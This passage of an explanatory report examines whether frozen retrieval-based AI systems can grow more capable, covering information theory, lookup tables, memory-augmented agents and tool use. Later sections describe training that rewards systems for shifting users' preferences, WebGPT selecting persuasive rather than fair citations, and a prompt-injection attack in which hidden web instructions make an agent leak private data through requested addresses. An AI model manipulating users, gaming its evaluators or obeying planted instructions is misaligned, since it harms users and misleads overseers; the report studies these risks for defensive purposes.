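In the example with corrections, the improvement came from the doctors, who knew things that the assistant didn't. The data-processing inequality is a general result about this in information theory. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, explains that processing data can make it less noisy or easier to work with, but can't add information about whatever someone is using it to predict.

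Let *W* be some fact about the world, and let *X* stand for everything the system has to go on, which is the store, the parameters and the question. The mutual information *I(W; A)* is the amount, in bits, by which seeing the answer *A* reduces uncertainty about *W*. The inequality is

$$I(W; A) \le I(W; X), \qquad X = (D, \theta, q)$$

To prove it, split the information that *X* and *A* jointly hold about *W* in two ways:

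$$I(W; X) + I(W; A \mid X) = I(W; A) + I(W; X \mid A)$$

The second term on the left is zero. Anyone who already knows the store, the parameters and the question learns nothing more about the world from the answer, because the only other input was independent random noise. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I(W; A)* can't exceed *I(W; X)*.

If a committee has changed a dose to either 10 or 20 milligrams, and nothing in the assistant's store, its parameters or the doctor's question makes one more likely than the other, the doctor's one bit of uncertainty remains after reading the answer, however confident it sounds. Neither a better retriever nor longer reasoning would help. Live retrieval would help, because it changes what is in *D*. So would a question that mentioned the new dose, since the question is also an input. Because the parameters count as input too, a RAG system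 can provide much more information than its store contains.

The same reasoning applies to a model that trains on its own output. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a training loop information-closed if it receives no fresh human data, no feedback from an environment and no check that is independent of the model. A closed loop can't systematically gain information about its target, and in practice it tends to lose some, because every round uses a finite sample and adds errors. In one case, researchers had a model judge answers by standards it had to infer for itself. Its judgments got worse although the answers stayed the same, because its standards drifted.

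Yet models that learn from their own output sometimes improve. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran a method called R-Zero on a model with four billion parameters. One part of the system writes mathematics questions, another answers each question several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4 and had declined by round 15. A decline would be expected from a closed loop, but the improvement up to round 4 is harder to explain if the loop was adding no information.

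### New conclusions from old facts

Mutual information does not measure how hard it is to extract what the data contains. *Information, Processes and Games* (2016) illustrates this with 3 × 5. The two numbers already determine the product, so in one sense a calculator that displays 15 has added nothing. Someone who can't multiply still learns something from the display, so whether computation increases information depends on who is looking at the result.

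*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) makes the same point with AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of games such as chess and learned by playing against itself. The rules can be written as a very short program, but AlphaZero's parameters ended up holding megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of each piece, and it played better than any human. By the data-processing inequality, it learned nothing that wasn't already in the rules and the learning procedure. The paper argues that this shows a flaw in the underlying measure of information, which assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

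They propose another measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. To test it, they used rows of 64 cells, each either on or off, and three rules that update each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbors. They ran each rule for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once because it only produces a repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results look random. They kept improving on rule 54 throughout training because it produces complicated patterns that a model can learn to recognize. All three rules are equally short, so the differences in learnable structure came from the computation of running them.

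*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that self-improvement is not near unless AI systems learn to build symbolic models. It still accepts that, although nothing can exceed the information in the inputs, more computation can improve access to that information.

This matters for a hospital assistant because its guidelines imply conclusions that nobody has written down. One document might mention that an antibiotic raises the level of a heart drug in the blood, and another that high levels of the heart drug cause dangerous rhythms. Neither warns against taking the two drugs together, but a strong generator could combine the facts and produce that warning.

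A harmful conclusion can also be implicit in harmless facts. In RSA encryption, the public key, which anyone may see, mathematically determines the private key that unlocks the messages. In information-theoretic terms, the private key is therefore already published. It stays secret because working it out would take an enormous amount of computation. A fixed store therefore sets no useful limit on how valuable or dangerous a single answer can be. That depends on how much the generator can work out before it replies.

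The proof about performance still holds. An assistant that discovers a drug interaction on Monday has to discover it again on Tuesday, because its store is fixed. AlphaZero, by contrast, could build on what it had worked out because training changed its parameters after each batch of games.

### Stored replies and perfect chess

A system can also behave competently without working anything out if someone has prepared its replies beforehand. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine built to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. People could type only a finite, though huge, number of different conversations in an hour. Block's imagined programmers go through them all and record the ones in which the second speaker's remarks are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha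 would have said.

When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that match all three lines so far, and so on for an hour. It would sound like Aunt Bertha, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behavior itself shows its lack of intelligence.

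Whether such a machine deserves to be called intelligent makes little difference to autonomous risk, because a machine that could run a cyberattack would be a problem either way. The more relevant objection is that nobody could build it. Block put the number of grammatical 20-word sentences at about 10³⁰ and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the argument needed only a logically possible machine. That may be enough to refute a definition of intelligence, but a risk assessment depends on what somebody could actually make.

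A chess endgame tablebase covers every legal position with up to a given number of pieces and records who wins with perfect play. Programs build it backwards from all the checkmates, finding the positions from which a player can force one on the next move and continuing until they find no more wins. The first complete seven-piece tablebase appeared in 2018. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, it covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position, and took five months to generate.

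In one of these positions, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves, or 517 moves by each player, before White makes a winning capture. A program can win it without a plan. At each turn, it looks up the positions it could move to and chooses the best one according to the table. It doesn't need to remember earlier moves, because the best move depends only on the current position. Chess engines already use tablebases to decide which endgames to aim for and how to finish them.

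A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The tablebase is a flawless policy for a small part of chess, even though it is only a file on a disk. The program that uses it could meet the first three conditions by having a fixed store, fixed parameters and no memory between moves. It would fail only the fourth, because software carries out the moves. Competence over hundreds of steps therefore does not prove that a system learns, remembers or plans.

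A tablebase for everything would be too large to build, which protects us from it. Chess has about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, roughly 90 times as many as with seven. Lichess' *Op1*, a partial eight-piece tablebase from 2025, covers only 1.3% of them and takes up 63 tebibytes. It includes about half the eight-piece endings that come up in real games, but a complete version is not expected soon.

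Chess is also an unusually easy case, because the board tells a player nearly everything. Someone investigating a fault in a computer network has to remember what they have already tried and what happened. A table for that job needs a separate entry for every possible history:

$$\text{entries} = (\text{possible observations})^{\text{steps}}$$

With 10 possible observations at each step, a table for 10 steps needs 10¹⁰ entries. At one byte each, that is 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. For 20 steps it needs 10²⁰ entries, or 100 million terabytes, more than five million times the size of the seven-piece tablebase. If only the latest observation mattered, 10 entries would be enough for any number of steps.

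A language model avoids this growth by computing its replies instead of storing them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The smallest model that Vollmer and colleagues tested has 24 billion parameters and would respond to any of these prompts, though many of the responses would be poor.

### A fixed model with a writable memory

The other way to avoid an enormous table is to let the system take notes. A language model that accepts a limited amount of text and always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Some simple tasks are impossible for any such machine. For example, it can't check whether all the brackets match in a text of any length, because a long enough text can have more unclosed brackets than the machine can count.

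Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that an external memory removes this limit. The proof uses an existing Google model with 540 billion parameters, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and changes none of them. A short ordinary program connects the model to the memory and repeats this cycle:

1. Fetch the next prompt from a particular place in the memory and fill in any stored values it refers to.
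2. Send the prompt to the model.
3. Look through the model's output for instructions to store something, and carry them out. One of them may determine which prompt comes next.
4. Stop if the next prompt is the word "halt". Otherwise, start again.

The prompts make the model imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. This machine, U₁₅,₂, has only 15 internal states and two symbols. But it is universal, so it can simulate any other computer if its tape holds the right symbols. Its rules are simple. For example, if it is in state A and reads a 0, it writes a 0, moves one place right and switches to state B.

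Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but in one state the symbol makes no difference, so there are 29 cases to check. Schuurmans ran all 29, and the model gave the right output every time. Each cycle therefore reproduces one step of the Turing machine exactly, so repeated cycles reproduce the whole computation.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The memory has no upper limit. No real memory is like that, but the same is true of every laptop, and people still call laptops general-purpose computers.
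- The model runs at temperature zero, a setting that makes it choose the most probable token every time.
- Something outside the model runs the cycle. Schuurmans allowed this program only simple text matching, which a finite automaton could do, so that the extra computing power couldn't come from there.
- The model gets every one of the 29 cases right. This took some effort in 2023. Not every model that Schuurmans tried succeeded, and Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else".

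Universality alone does not make a system dangerous, since even a machine with 15 states can be universal. A universal computer does nothing until someone gives it a program, and here Schuurmans wrote the program. The proof gives no reason to think that the model could have written it, or that it would learn anything from its notes.

In the proof, the model acts only as a lookup table with 29 entries. A table with no memory needed 10²⁰ entries to handle 20 steps of history, but with a writable memory, 29 entries are enough to run any program. Freezing a model therefore gives no assurance about what it could compute once it has a writable memory and something to run the cycle. How well real models use a memory is a separate, practical question.

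*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) does without the external memory. If a model can generate text without limit, its own output can serve as the tape. A retrieval-only system could in principle do the same while it reasons about a single question, so operators who want to limit what it can compute need to cap the length of its reasoning. The text it generated while reasoning would still disappear once it had answered.

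### When a person closes the loop

A clerk with a notebook could run the cycle in Schuurmans's proof in place of software, because the matching is simple enough to do by hand. The clerk would type in each prompt, copy down the output and look up what to type next. The model would keep no memory between prompts, and its output would go only to a person, as the third and fourth conditions require. The clerk and the model together would still be a general-purpose computer, although a very slow one.

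Block gives an example of a person in this position. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each grandmaster's moves in the game against the other. The grandmasters are really playing each other, and Jones makes moves without working out any of them.

In a hospital, the loop might look like ordinary care. A doctor enters a patient's latest blood result, asks the assistant for the next dose, gives it, and comes back the following day with a new result. In symbols, the patient's condition *w* changes with each answer, and the next question depends on that condition:

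$$w_{t+1} = g(w_t, a_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = h(w_{t+1})$$

The function *g* describes how the patient responds, and *h* describes how the doctor turns the result into a question. The assistant keeps no record of earlier questions, but the patient's blood carries the effects of every earlier dose, as the chessboard carries the effects of every earlier move. The assistant's expected score on a fixed test does not change. Yet the doctor and the assistant together steer the patient's condition over time, and no single answer needs to contain the whole course of treatment.

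Having a doctor carry out the answers slows things down. At one minute per move, a person would need more than eight and a half hours to play White's side of the 517-move win, while a program that took a hundredth of a second per move would need about five seconds. The doctor can also refuse to carry out an answer, but this is a safeguard only if they can recognize a bad one. Hardly anyone could recognize a bad move in the middle of a 517-move endgame, though a cited guideline makes it easier to recognize a bad dose.

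## Experiments that let the system learn

A doctor who brings each day's blood result back to the assistant gives it feedback manually. Researchers have also built systems that get feedback without a person relaying it, and that learn by writing to their own store or changing their own parameters. The proof that performance can't rise doesn't cover these systems, but that alone doesn't show that a real model would learn anything useful. Experiments since 2023 show that many do, though the gains often level off and sometimes reverse.

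Most of the systems in these experiments also break the fourth condition, because they are agents that operate websites, fix software or move simulated robots. The researchers compare each agent with and without its memory to separate the effect of memory from the effect of acting.

### One lesson from start to finish

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, give an example from a copy of GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The task was to create a private project called "planner" and add two people to it. The language model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, and the cycle had four steps:

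1. The agent attempted the task eight times and succeeded once. A recurring mistake was to follow a link labeled "Invite team members and collaborators", which leads to GitLab's help pages instead of the form for adding members.
2. An automated judge read the record of each attempt and decided whether it had succeeded and whether the reasoning was sound. A success reached by faulty reasoning went down as something to learn from, like a failure.
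3. The system compared the eight attempts and wrote a lesson, which explained that the link only leads to documentation and described how to send the invitations properly. It then checked related entries in its memory, so that it could merge duplicates and replace outdated advice.
4. When a similar task came up, the system retrieved the lesson and added it to the agent's prompt.

Four similar tasks followed. Without a memory, the agent failed all eight attempts at each of them. With the lesson, it succeeded every time.

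The last step is ordinary retrieval, much like the oral cancer assistant's search of its guideline. The process counts as learning because the system wrote the entry itself, after its work had been evaluated.

The researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the later tasks closely resembled the first. The average gain was much smaller. On 764 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of ordinary websites, the memory raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 64.2% to 72.9%.

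### What the agents wrote down

Later experiments followed the example of two systems from 2023. Reflexion recorded an agent's comments on its own attempts for use in later ones. Voyager explored the video game Minecraft and turned what worked into reusable skills. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to websites. Its agent, based on GPT-4o, proposes a small skill to practice, such as identifying a pill on Drugs.com from its markings and color. A language model judges whether the attempt worked. If it did, the system turns the steps into a short Python program and tests it.

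The agent did this for 160 rounds on each website, and some of its later programs called earlier ones. The pill program came with a log of its repairs. Its code for finding the search button had matched several items on the page, so the system rewrote the code to pick out the right one. On 57 tasks from four live websites, the saved programs raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 56.2%, although the rate on a car-buying site didn't change. The researchers checked every action for safety before letting it run.

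*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stored advice instead of code. After each task, a language model writes up to three short notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. In one case, a user asked for the date of their first purchase from a shop. Without a memory, the agent looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest purchase. With a note from an earlier task, it went through the full order history and found the right date. Adding notes about failures to those about successes raised the success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

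*Memento* is the closest of these systems to a question-answering product, though it searches the live web for its answers. One frozen model plans how to answer a question and another carries out the plan. A "case bank" stores each past task *s*, the plan *a* and a mark *r* for whether it worked. The rule for choosing a plan looks much like the formula of Lewis and colleagues for RAG:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

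$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{(s_t, a_t, r_t)\}$$

*M* is the case bank, *c* is a stored case, and μ is the weight that the retriever gives to that case. The last factor is the probability that the frozen model will then produce plan *a*. The system retrieves past cases where a RAG system would retrieve passages, and the second equation describes how each finished task is added to the case bank.

In one version of *Memento*, a small neural network also uses the marks to learn which cases tend to help. The language model stays frozen, but the retriever's parameters change. A supplier's promise that its language model never changes is therefore not enough to show that a product meets the second condition.

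The largest gain comes from *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, November 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot using camera images and readings of the robot's position. The model had an outline of each task, written after it reviewed one demonstration, and practiced the task up to 15 times. After each attempt, it could rewrite a file of notes, limited to 32 kilobytes (roughly 5,000 words), on how to do the task, tell when it was finished and recover from mistakes. The researchers then froze the notes and tested the model on 510 new scenes.

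On the tasks that needed the most precision, the notes raised the success rate from 11.3% to 82.5%. The model did more than replay old movements, since in a typical run only 11% of the positions it moved the arms to were within a centimeter of any position in the notes.

| Experiment | Frozen language model | What the system wrote | Source of feedback | Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
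| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Python programs | A language model and test runs | WebArena | 22.6% | 29.8% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Short notes | The same model | WebArena | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| *Memento* | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Past tasks, plans and results | A mark for success or failure | Seven sets of factual questions | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lessons with conditions for their use | An automated judge | WebArena | 64.2% | 72.9% |
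| Yao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | A file of notes for each task | The simulator's score | EBench, a robot benchmark | 46.7% | 81.7% |

The rows can't be compared because the models and tests differ. Even the WebArena experiments used different sets of tasks. In the last row, the robot had its outline of the task in both conditions, so the 35-point gain comes from the notes it made during practice.

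These results fit the definition of self-improvement because the system's own writing improved its ability, and the improvement lasted from one task to the next. But people set up each learning loop by choosing the tasks, writing the instructions for judging and note-taking, and deciding when practice would end. The gains were also on benchmarks, where tasks resemble each other and success is clearly defined. Getting better at a task such as inserting pegs doesn't improve a robot's ability to design robots.

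Written lessons can also help systems that didn't write them. When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra's notes to a weaker model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, its success rate rose from 23.8% to 53.8%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved from 0.8% to 13.1%, but it often failed to grip objects firmly, which GPT-6 Astra did so consistently that its notes never mentioned it. If hospital staff loaded another system's lessons into an assistant with a fixed store, the assistant could similarly become much more capable overnight without any change to its model.

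### Learning without an answer key

The feedback can come from the system itself instead of a person or an answer key. Ouyang and colleagues had the agent's own language model judge its attempts without seeing the correct results. On the shopping tasks, the judge was right only 72.7% of the time, but the notes still helped. When the researchers simulated judges of varying accuracy, success rates were similar with judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and highest with a perfect judge.

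Yao and colleagues tested the same question on eight tasks by hiding the simulator's verdict during practice, so the model had to work out from its own record whether it had succeeded. On the last five practice scenes of four of these tasks, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 95% when it knew the verdicts and 35% when it had no notes. The model therefore kept three-quarters of the gain without the verdicts. On the four tasks that needed high precision, hiding the verdict did not change the overall success rate.

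A system can learn the wrong behavior even from a benchmark's official verdicts. Song and colleagues found that WebArena sometimes marked an answer such as "N/A" as correct when the agent had given up partway through a search. A system that stored this as a success would learn to give up again. When the researchers replaced their judge, which also examines the reasoning, with plain success or failure labels, success rates fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points on the five websites.

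Agents may need little human work to learn from their own logs. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes an open-source library for this kind of learning. In its experiments, one model ran the agent, extracted the lessons and combined the overlapping ones, with no separate teacher and no human labeling. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 290 lessons from 147 records of past tasks. People still had to install the library, but they didn't have to write or approve each lesson afterward.

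Good feedback would be harder to get in a hospital than on a website. An agent can immediately check whether a new member appears in a list, but a treatment's effect may take months to appear, and a change in the patient may have other causes. An assistant that saved its own answers would probably have to rely on doctors' approval or its own judgment, and either the doctors or the assistant could accept a convincing mistake.

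### Where the gains stop

*Memento* provides a learning curve over five rounds of questions. With the case bank and the trained retriever, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 85.4%. Without the case bank, it rose slightly more, from 78.7% to 84.5%. The bank's advantage shrank from 1.8 points to about 1, so most of the improvement can't be credited to it. The paper attributes the curve's leveling off to limited material, since there were only about 3,000 training questions and each round contained fewer cases that the system hadn't already seen.

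A larger memory can also make an agent worse. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of 450 software problems and regularly tested it on the first 50 and on another 50 it never trained on. Two older memory systems, including *ReasoningBank* by Ouyang and colleagues, helped at first but eventually did worse than no memory. After 400 problems, *ReasoningBank* had 665 entries, while a newer system had only 83. The newer system solved 86% of the first 50 problems and 82% of the unseen ones, at least 22 percentage points more than either older system.

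Useful entries may have become harder to find among so many others, and a misleading lesson can do damage every time the system retrieves it. Ouyang and colleagues had seen a smaller version of the problem when their agent's success rate on shopping tasks fell from 49.7% with one past experience in the prompt to 44.4% with four.

Pruning doesn't fully solve the problem, because a system can also damage good lessons by rewriting them. When Song and colleagues let their system freely rewrite its entries, its WebArena score fell to 54.6%, almost ten points below its score with no memory. But in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the robot's notes improved with repeated rewriting. Each of those files covered one task and only a short period of practice, so errors may have had less chance to build up.

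*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) recommends testing a lesson before storing it. Its experiments check each lesson against several groups of cases, since a lesson that helps with the task it came from may do harm elsewhere. Some harmful lessons can be repaired by narrowing when they apply.

Some reported gains also have simpler explanations. Agents that learn from experience often get extra attempts, which help even if nothing carries over between them. On four WebArena sites, Song and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol without a memory succeeded on 64.3% of single attempts, but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. They argue that a self-improving system should have to beat plain retries under the same conditions. Their own system averaged 71.8% per attempt on those sites, close to the eight-attempt result without a memory, but it had used eight attempts per task to build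 its memory.

They also cite an experiment in which another group replaced agents' stored lessons with meaningless symbols and found that success didn't always fall. When it didn't fall, the content of the lessons can't have been what helped.

Results may not carry over to newer models either. Ouyang and colleagues reported gains of 4.6 to 8.3 points on WebArena with models from 2025. When Song and colleagues ran the same method with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain was 0.2 points, even though they gave the system official results and reference answers while it built its memory. The newer model's strength can't fully explain the small gain, because the gain was also under a point with the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Song and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

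More freedom to change the system doesn't guarantee more improvement. In another test by Yao and colleagues, one copy of GPT-6 Astra acted as a critic and, over five rounds, could revise both a written playbook and the program connecting the model to the robot. The success rate rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%, compared with 76.7% on the same scenes with the simple file of notes. In the critic's setup, a separately trained program moved the robot's arms, and better instructions could do little to correct its clumsy movements.

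None of these experiments shows improvement that keeps accelerating. That would require the lessons a system learns to make it better at learning. The systems above kept the same methods for judging attempts and writing notes, so each could get better at its tasks without getting better at learning. Training the model itself is one way to make a system better at learning.

### Changing the parameters

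*Self-Adapting Language Models* (SEAL, 2025) describes a system that directly violates the second condition. A language model writes its own training examples, and training on them updates its parameters. The system then favors the kinds of examples that led to better results.

Later work combines the two kinds of learning. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) compares a frozen model that reads from a growing memory with a model trained to absorb the memory's contents. The frozen model averaged 55.9 across four subjects when its memory held raw experience. Adding general insights drawn from that experience raised the average to 58.3, but then adding a layer of recorded behavior lowered it to 57.2. Training can get around the limits of the prompt because the model doesn't have to retrieve lessons its parameters already contain.

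*OPD-Evolver* (2026) comes closer to improving the ability to learn. Its agent keeps a memory of past attempts, tips, skills and tools. Training changes the model's parameters so that it gets better at choosing what to retrieve, acting on it, writing new entries and maintaining old ones. This training is guided by hindsight from tasks the agent has finished. Models with four and nine billion parameters outperformed other memory systems on four benchmarks and were competitive with a model of 397 billion parameters.

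This does change how well a system learns from experience, but developers designed and ran the training. More training also does not always help. The performance of Wang and colleagues' self-trained mathematics model eventually declined.

Parameter changes are also harder to undo. Training on new material can overwrite older abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Zheng and colleagues give this as one reason to store skills as programs instead. A hospital could read all 5,000 words of a robot's notes in under an hour and delete a bad instruction, but it would have no comparable way to find and remove one bad lesson from billions of parameters.

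### Training that rewards changing the users

A system that learns from the results of its predictions can improve its score by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied which training methods lead a system to change the world in this way.

In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction was always zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other would stop varying in the next round and become easy to predict. A deliberately bad prediction would therefore lower the program's score in that round but raise it in the next.

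Under ordinary training, the program almost never made the bad prediction. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad prediction. The scoring rule had not changed, but selection favored copies that had made their own future easier.

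Another test was a game in which the program played against its own previous move. Its reward in each round was

$$R_t = \mathbf{1}[a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_t = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where each bracketed term is 1 if the program made that move and 0 otherwise. Cooperating costs half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers had set the program to maximize only the current reward, so it should never have cooperated. With ordinary training it almost never did, but with population-based training and large populations it often did.

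Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move, could fail even without a population. In three of five runs, the program ended up cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so when it cooperated, it often received the reward for having cooperated in the previous round. Setting a program to ignore the future therefore does not reliably stop it from learning to influence the future.

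The researchers also simulated a news service. A small neural network chose the top article for each reader and learned to predict which article the reader would click. By design, seeing a topic increased a reader's interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. The readers would therefore change under any training method, so the experiment tested whether population-based training would change them more.

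With population-based training, which selected among 20 copies for accuracy, predictions improved faster, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and usually became a single type within a few hundred steps. Below 60% accuracy, population-based training changed readers less than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Above that level it changed them more, which suggests only fairly accurate programs could benefit from the effect.

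Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the copies between separate environments, so that a copy that changed its environment would leave the benefit to the next copy. This mostly worked in the two small tests but didn't work well in the news simulation. The consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues later proposed would rule out this use of population-based training.

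These were tiny programs, and the researchers built the simulated readers to be easy to influence. The experiments show that the mechanism can work, but not how common it is in real products. The mechanism doesn't require a system that plans, or even one that represents its users as people it could change.

Selection could also operate on systems that are retrieval-only at every moment. Suppose a supplier runs 20 slightly different versions of an assistant, each serving its own hospital. Every month, it replaces the four that doctors rate lowest with copies of the four they rate highest. After a year, the surviving versions may be those that led their doctors to be satisfied with less, even though anyone inspecting a single version would find that it still met all four conditions.

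## Experiments that add live search, tools and action

Developers can also give a system new abilities, without the system learning anything, by connecting it to more than a fixed store. Since 2021, researchers have connected language models to search engines, calculators, online shops and laboratory robots. Some of these connections only improve the model's answers, while others let it act.

### A model with a text browser

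*WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), was an early step from a fixed store to live retrieval. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a browser that displayed web pages as plain text, and trained the model to answer questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model searched the current web through Microsoft's Bing, whereas the RAG system of Lewis and colleagues had searched a frozen copy of Wikipedia.

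At each step, the model received the question, the text of the current page and a short summary of its progress. It replied with one command, and could:

- send a query to Bing
- follow a link on the page
- find a piece of text on the page
- scroll, go back or return to the top
- quote a passage to use as a reference
- stop browsing, then either write an answer or skip the question

The program ignored anything else the model wrote. Each step started afresh, so the summary was the model's only record of earlier steps. The system was already an agent as defined here, but it could do little except read.

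GPT-3 couldn't use these commands at first, so the researchers trained it to imitate people who had used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers, and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the second model scored highest.

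Human judges preferred its answers to those of the people it had imitated 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, a higher share than GPT-3's but a lower one than people's. It sometimes trusted poor sources. For example, when asked whether a wish would come true, it replied that the power of thought could make it happen.

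Nakano and colleagues noticed that their training rewarded the model for picking references that judges would find convincing, even if those references didn't fairly reflect the evidence. This is a mild, real example of the behavior people worry about in an oracle, which is choosing its words for their effect on the reader.

They considered the risk of the model exploiting side effects of its actions very low, because it could only send queries and follow existing links, and it seemed far too weak to get around those limits. They were more concerned that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if the people it imitated had never done this, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behavior if the model stumbled on it.

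The researchers concluded that as models become more capable, developers should face a greater burden of proof before giving them web access, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests to catch exploitative behavior early.

### What a request can change or reveal

Some readers objected at the time that following a link can change something. To load a page, a browser normally sends the website a GET request, which by convention is meant only to retrieve information. Many websites don't follow this convention, so opening one of their links can log users out, delete files or ban people. This is one reason browsers became more cautious about loading links in advance.

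Suppose a hospital's appointment reminders include a link that cancels the appointment as soon as anyone opens it. An assistant that opened the link to check the date would cancel the appointment, even though the hospital meant only to let it read. Whether access is really read-only therefore depends partly on how other people built their websites.

A request also sends information out. WebGPT sent every query to Bing's servers, and a query about a patient with a rare combination of symptoms might identify the patient. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker could cause such a leak deliberately. The attacker hides instructions on a web page for the model to open an address with private data added to it, then reads the data in the log of the site at that address. The user may not notice, because the request can happen in the background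 when the system loads an image.

A list of trusted websites doesn't fully prevent this, because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere. OpenAI instead lets ChatGPT open an address automatically only if a separate crawler, which has no access to conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the system tries another site or shows the user a warning.

The check makes it hard to write private data into an address, but the choice of address can still carry information. If an attacker's site had 1,024 public pages, the attacker could learn up to 10 bits from which one the model opened. A random eight-letter password contains about 38 bits, so four requests would be enough to leak it. OpenAI describes the check as one layer of defense and doesn't claim that it makes browsing safe in general.

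Live retrieval therefore weakens the fourth condition as well as the first, because some of the system's output now goes to strangers' computers.

### ReAct and Toolformer

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, got a model to use tools without training it to do so. They gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, up to six worked examples in which a person repeatedly wrote down a thought, took an action and read the result. The model then followed the same pattern. With three commands for using Wikipedia, it correctly answered 27.4% of questions that required facts from several articles, slightly fewer than when it reasoned without searching (29.4%). Combining the two methods raised accuracy to 35.1%. In a text game, it completed 71% of household tasks with the best set of examples, compared with 45% when it acted without writing down thoughts. In 40% of attempts in a simulated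 shop, it chose a product that met every requirement.

The model used the same parameters to look up facts and to shop, and only the examples and available commands differed. The researchers deliberately left out dangerous commands, so the model could not edit Wikipedia or make real purchases.

*ReAct* attributes the gains to combining reasoning with action, but *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. In its experiments, success in the household game depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and even replacing words with synonyms could affect the results. This is a good reason to doubt that these early models planned well, but a system can still act by copying a similar example.

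Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model with 6.7 billion parameters learn when to use a tool, mostly from its own feedback. It had five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. After seeing a few examples, the model inserted tool requests into ordinary text. A program carried out each request and kept it only if

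$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$$

*L*⁺ is the model's error in predicting the next words when it has the tool's result, *L*⁻ is its error without the result, and τ is the smallest improvement that counts. The researchers then trained the model on the text that contained the useful requests. On three sets of arithmetic problems, it scored between 6% and 15% with its tools off and between 29% and 44% with them on. It beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. It could make only one request per question, so it couldn't use one tool's result as input to another.

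None of these five tools changes anything outside the system. A calculator technically violates the fourth condition, because the model is operating another program, but that program only returns a number.

### How much tools add

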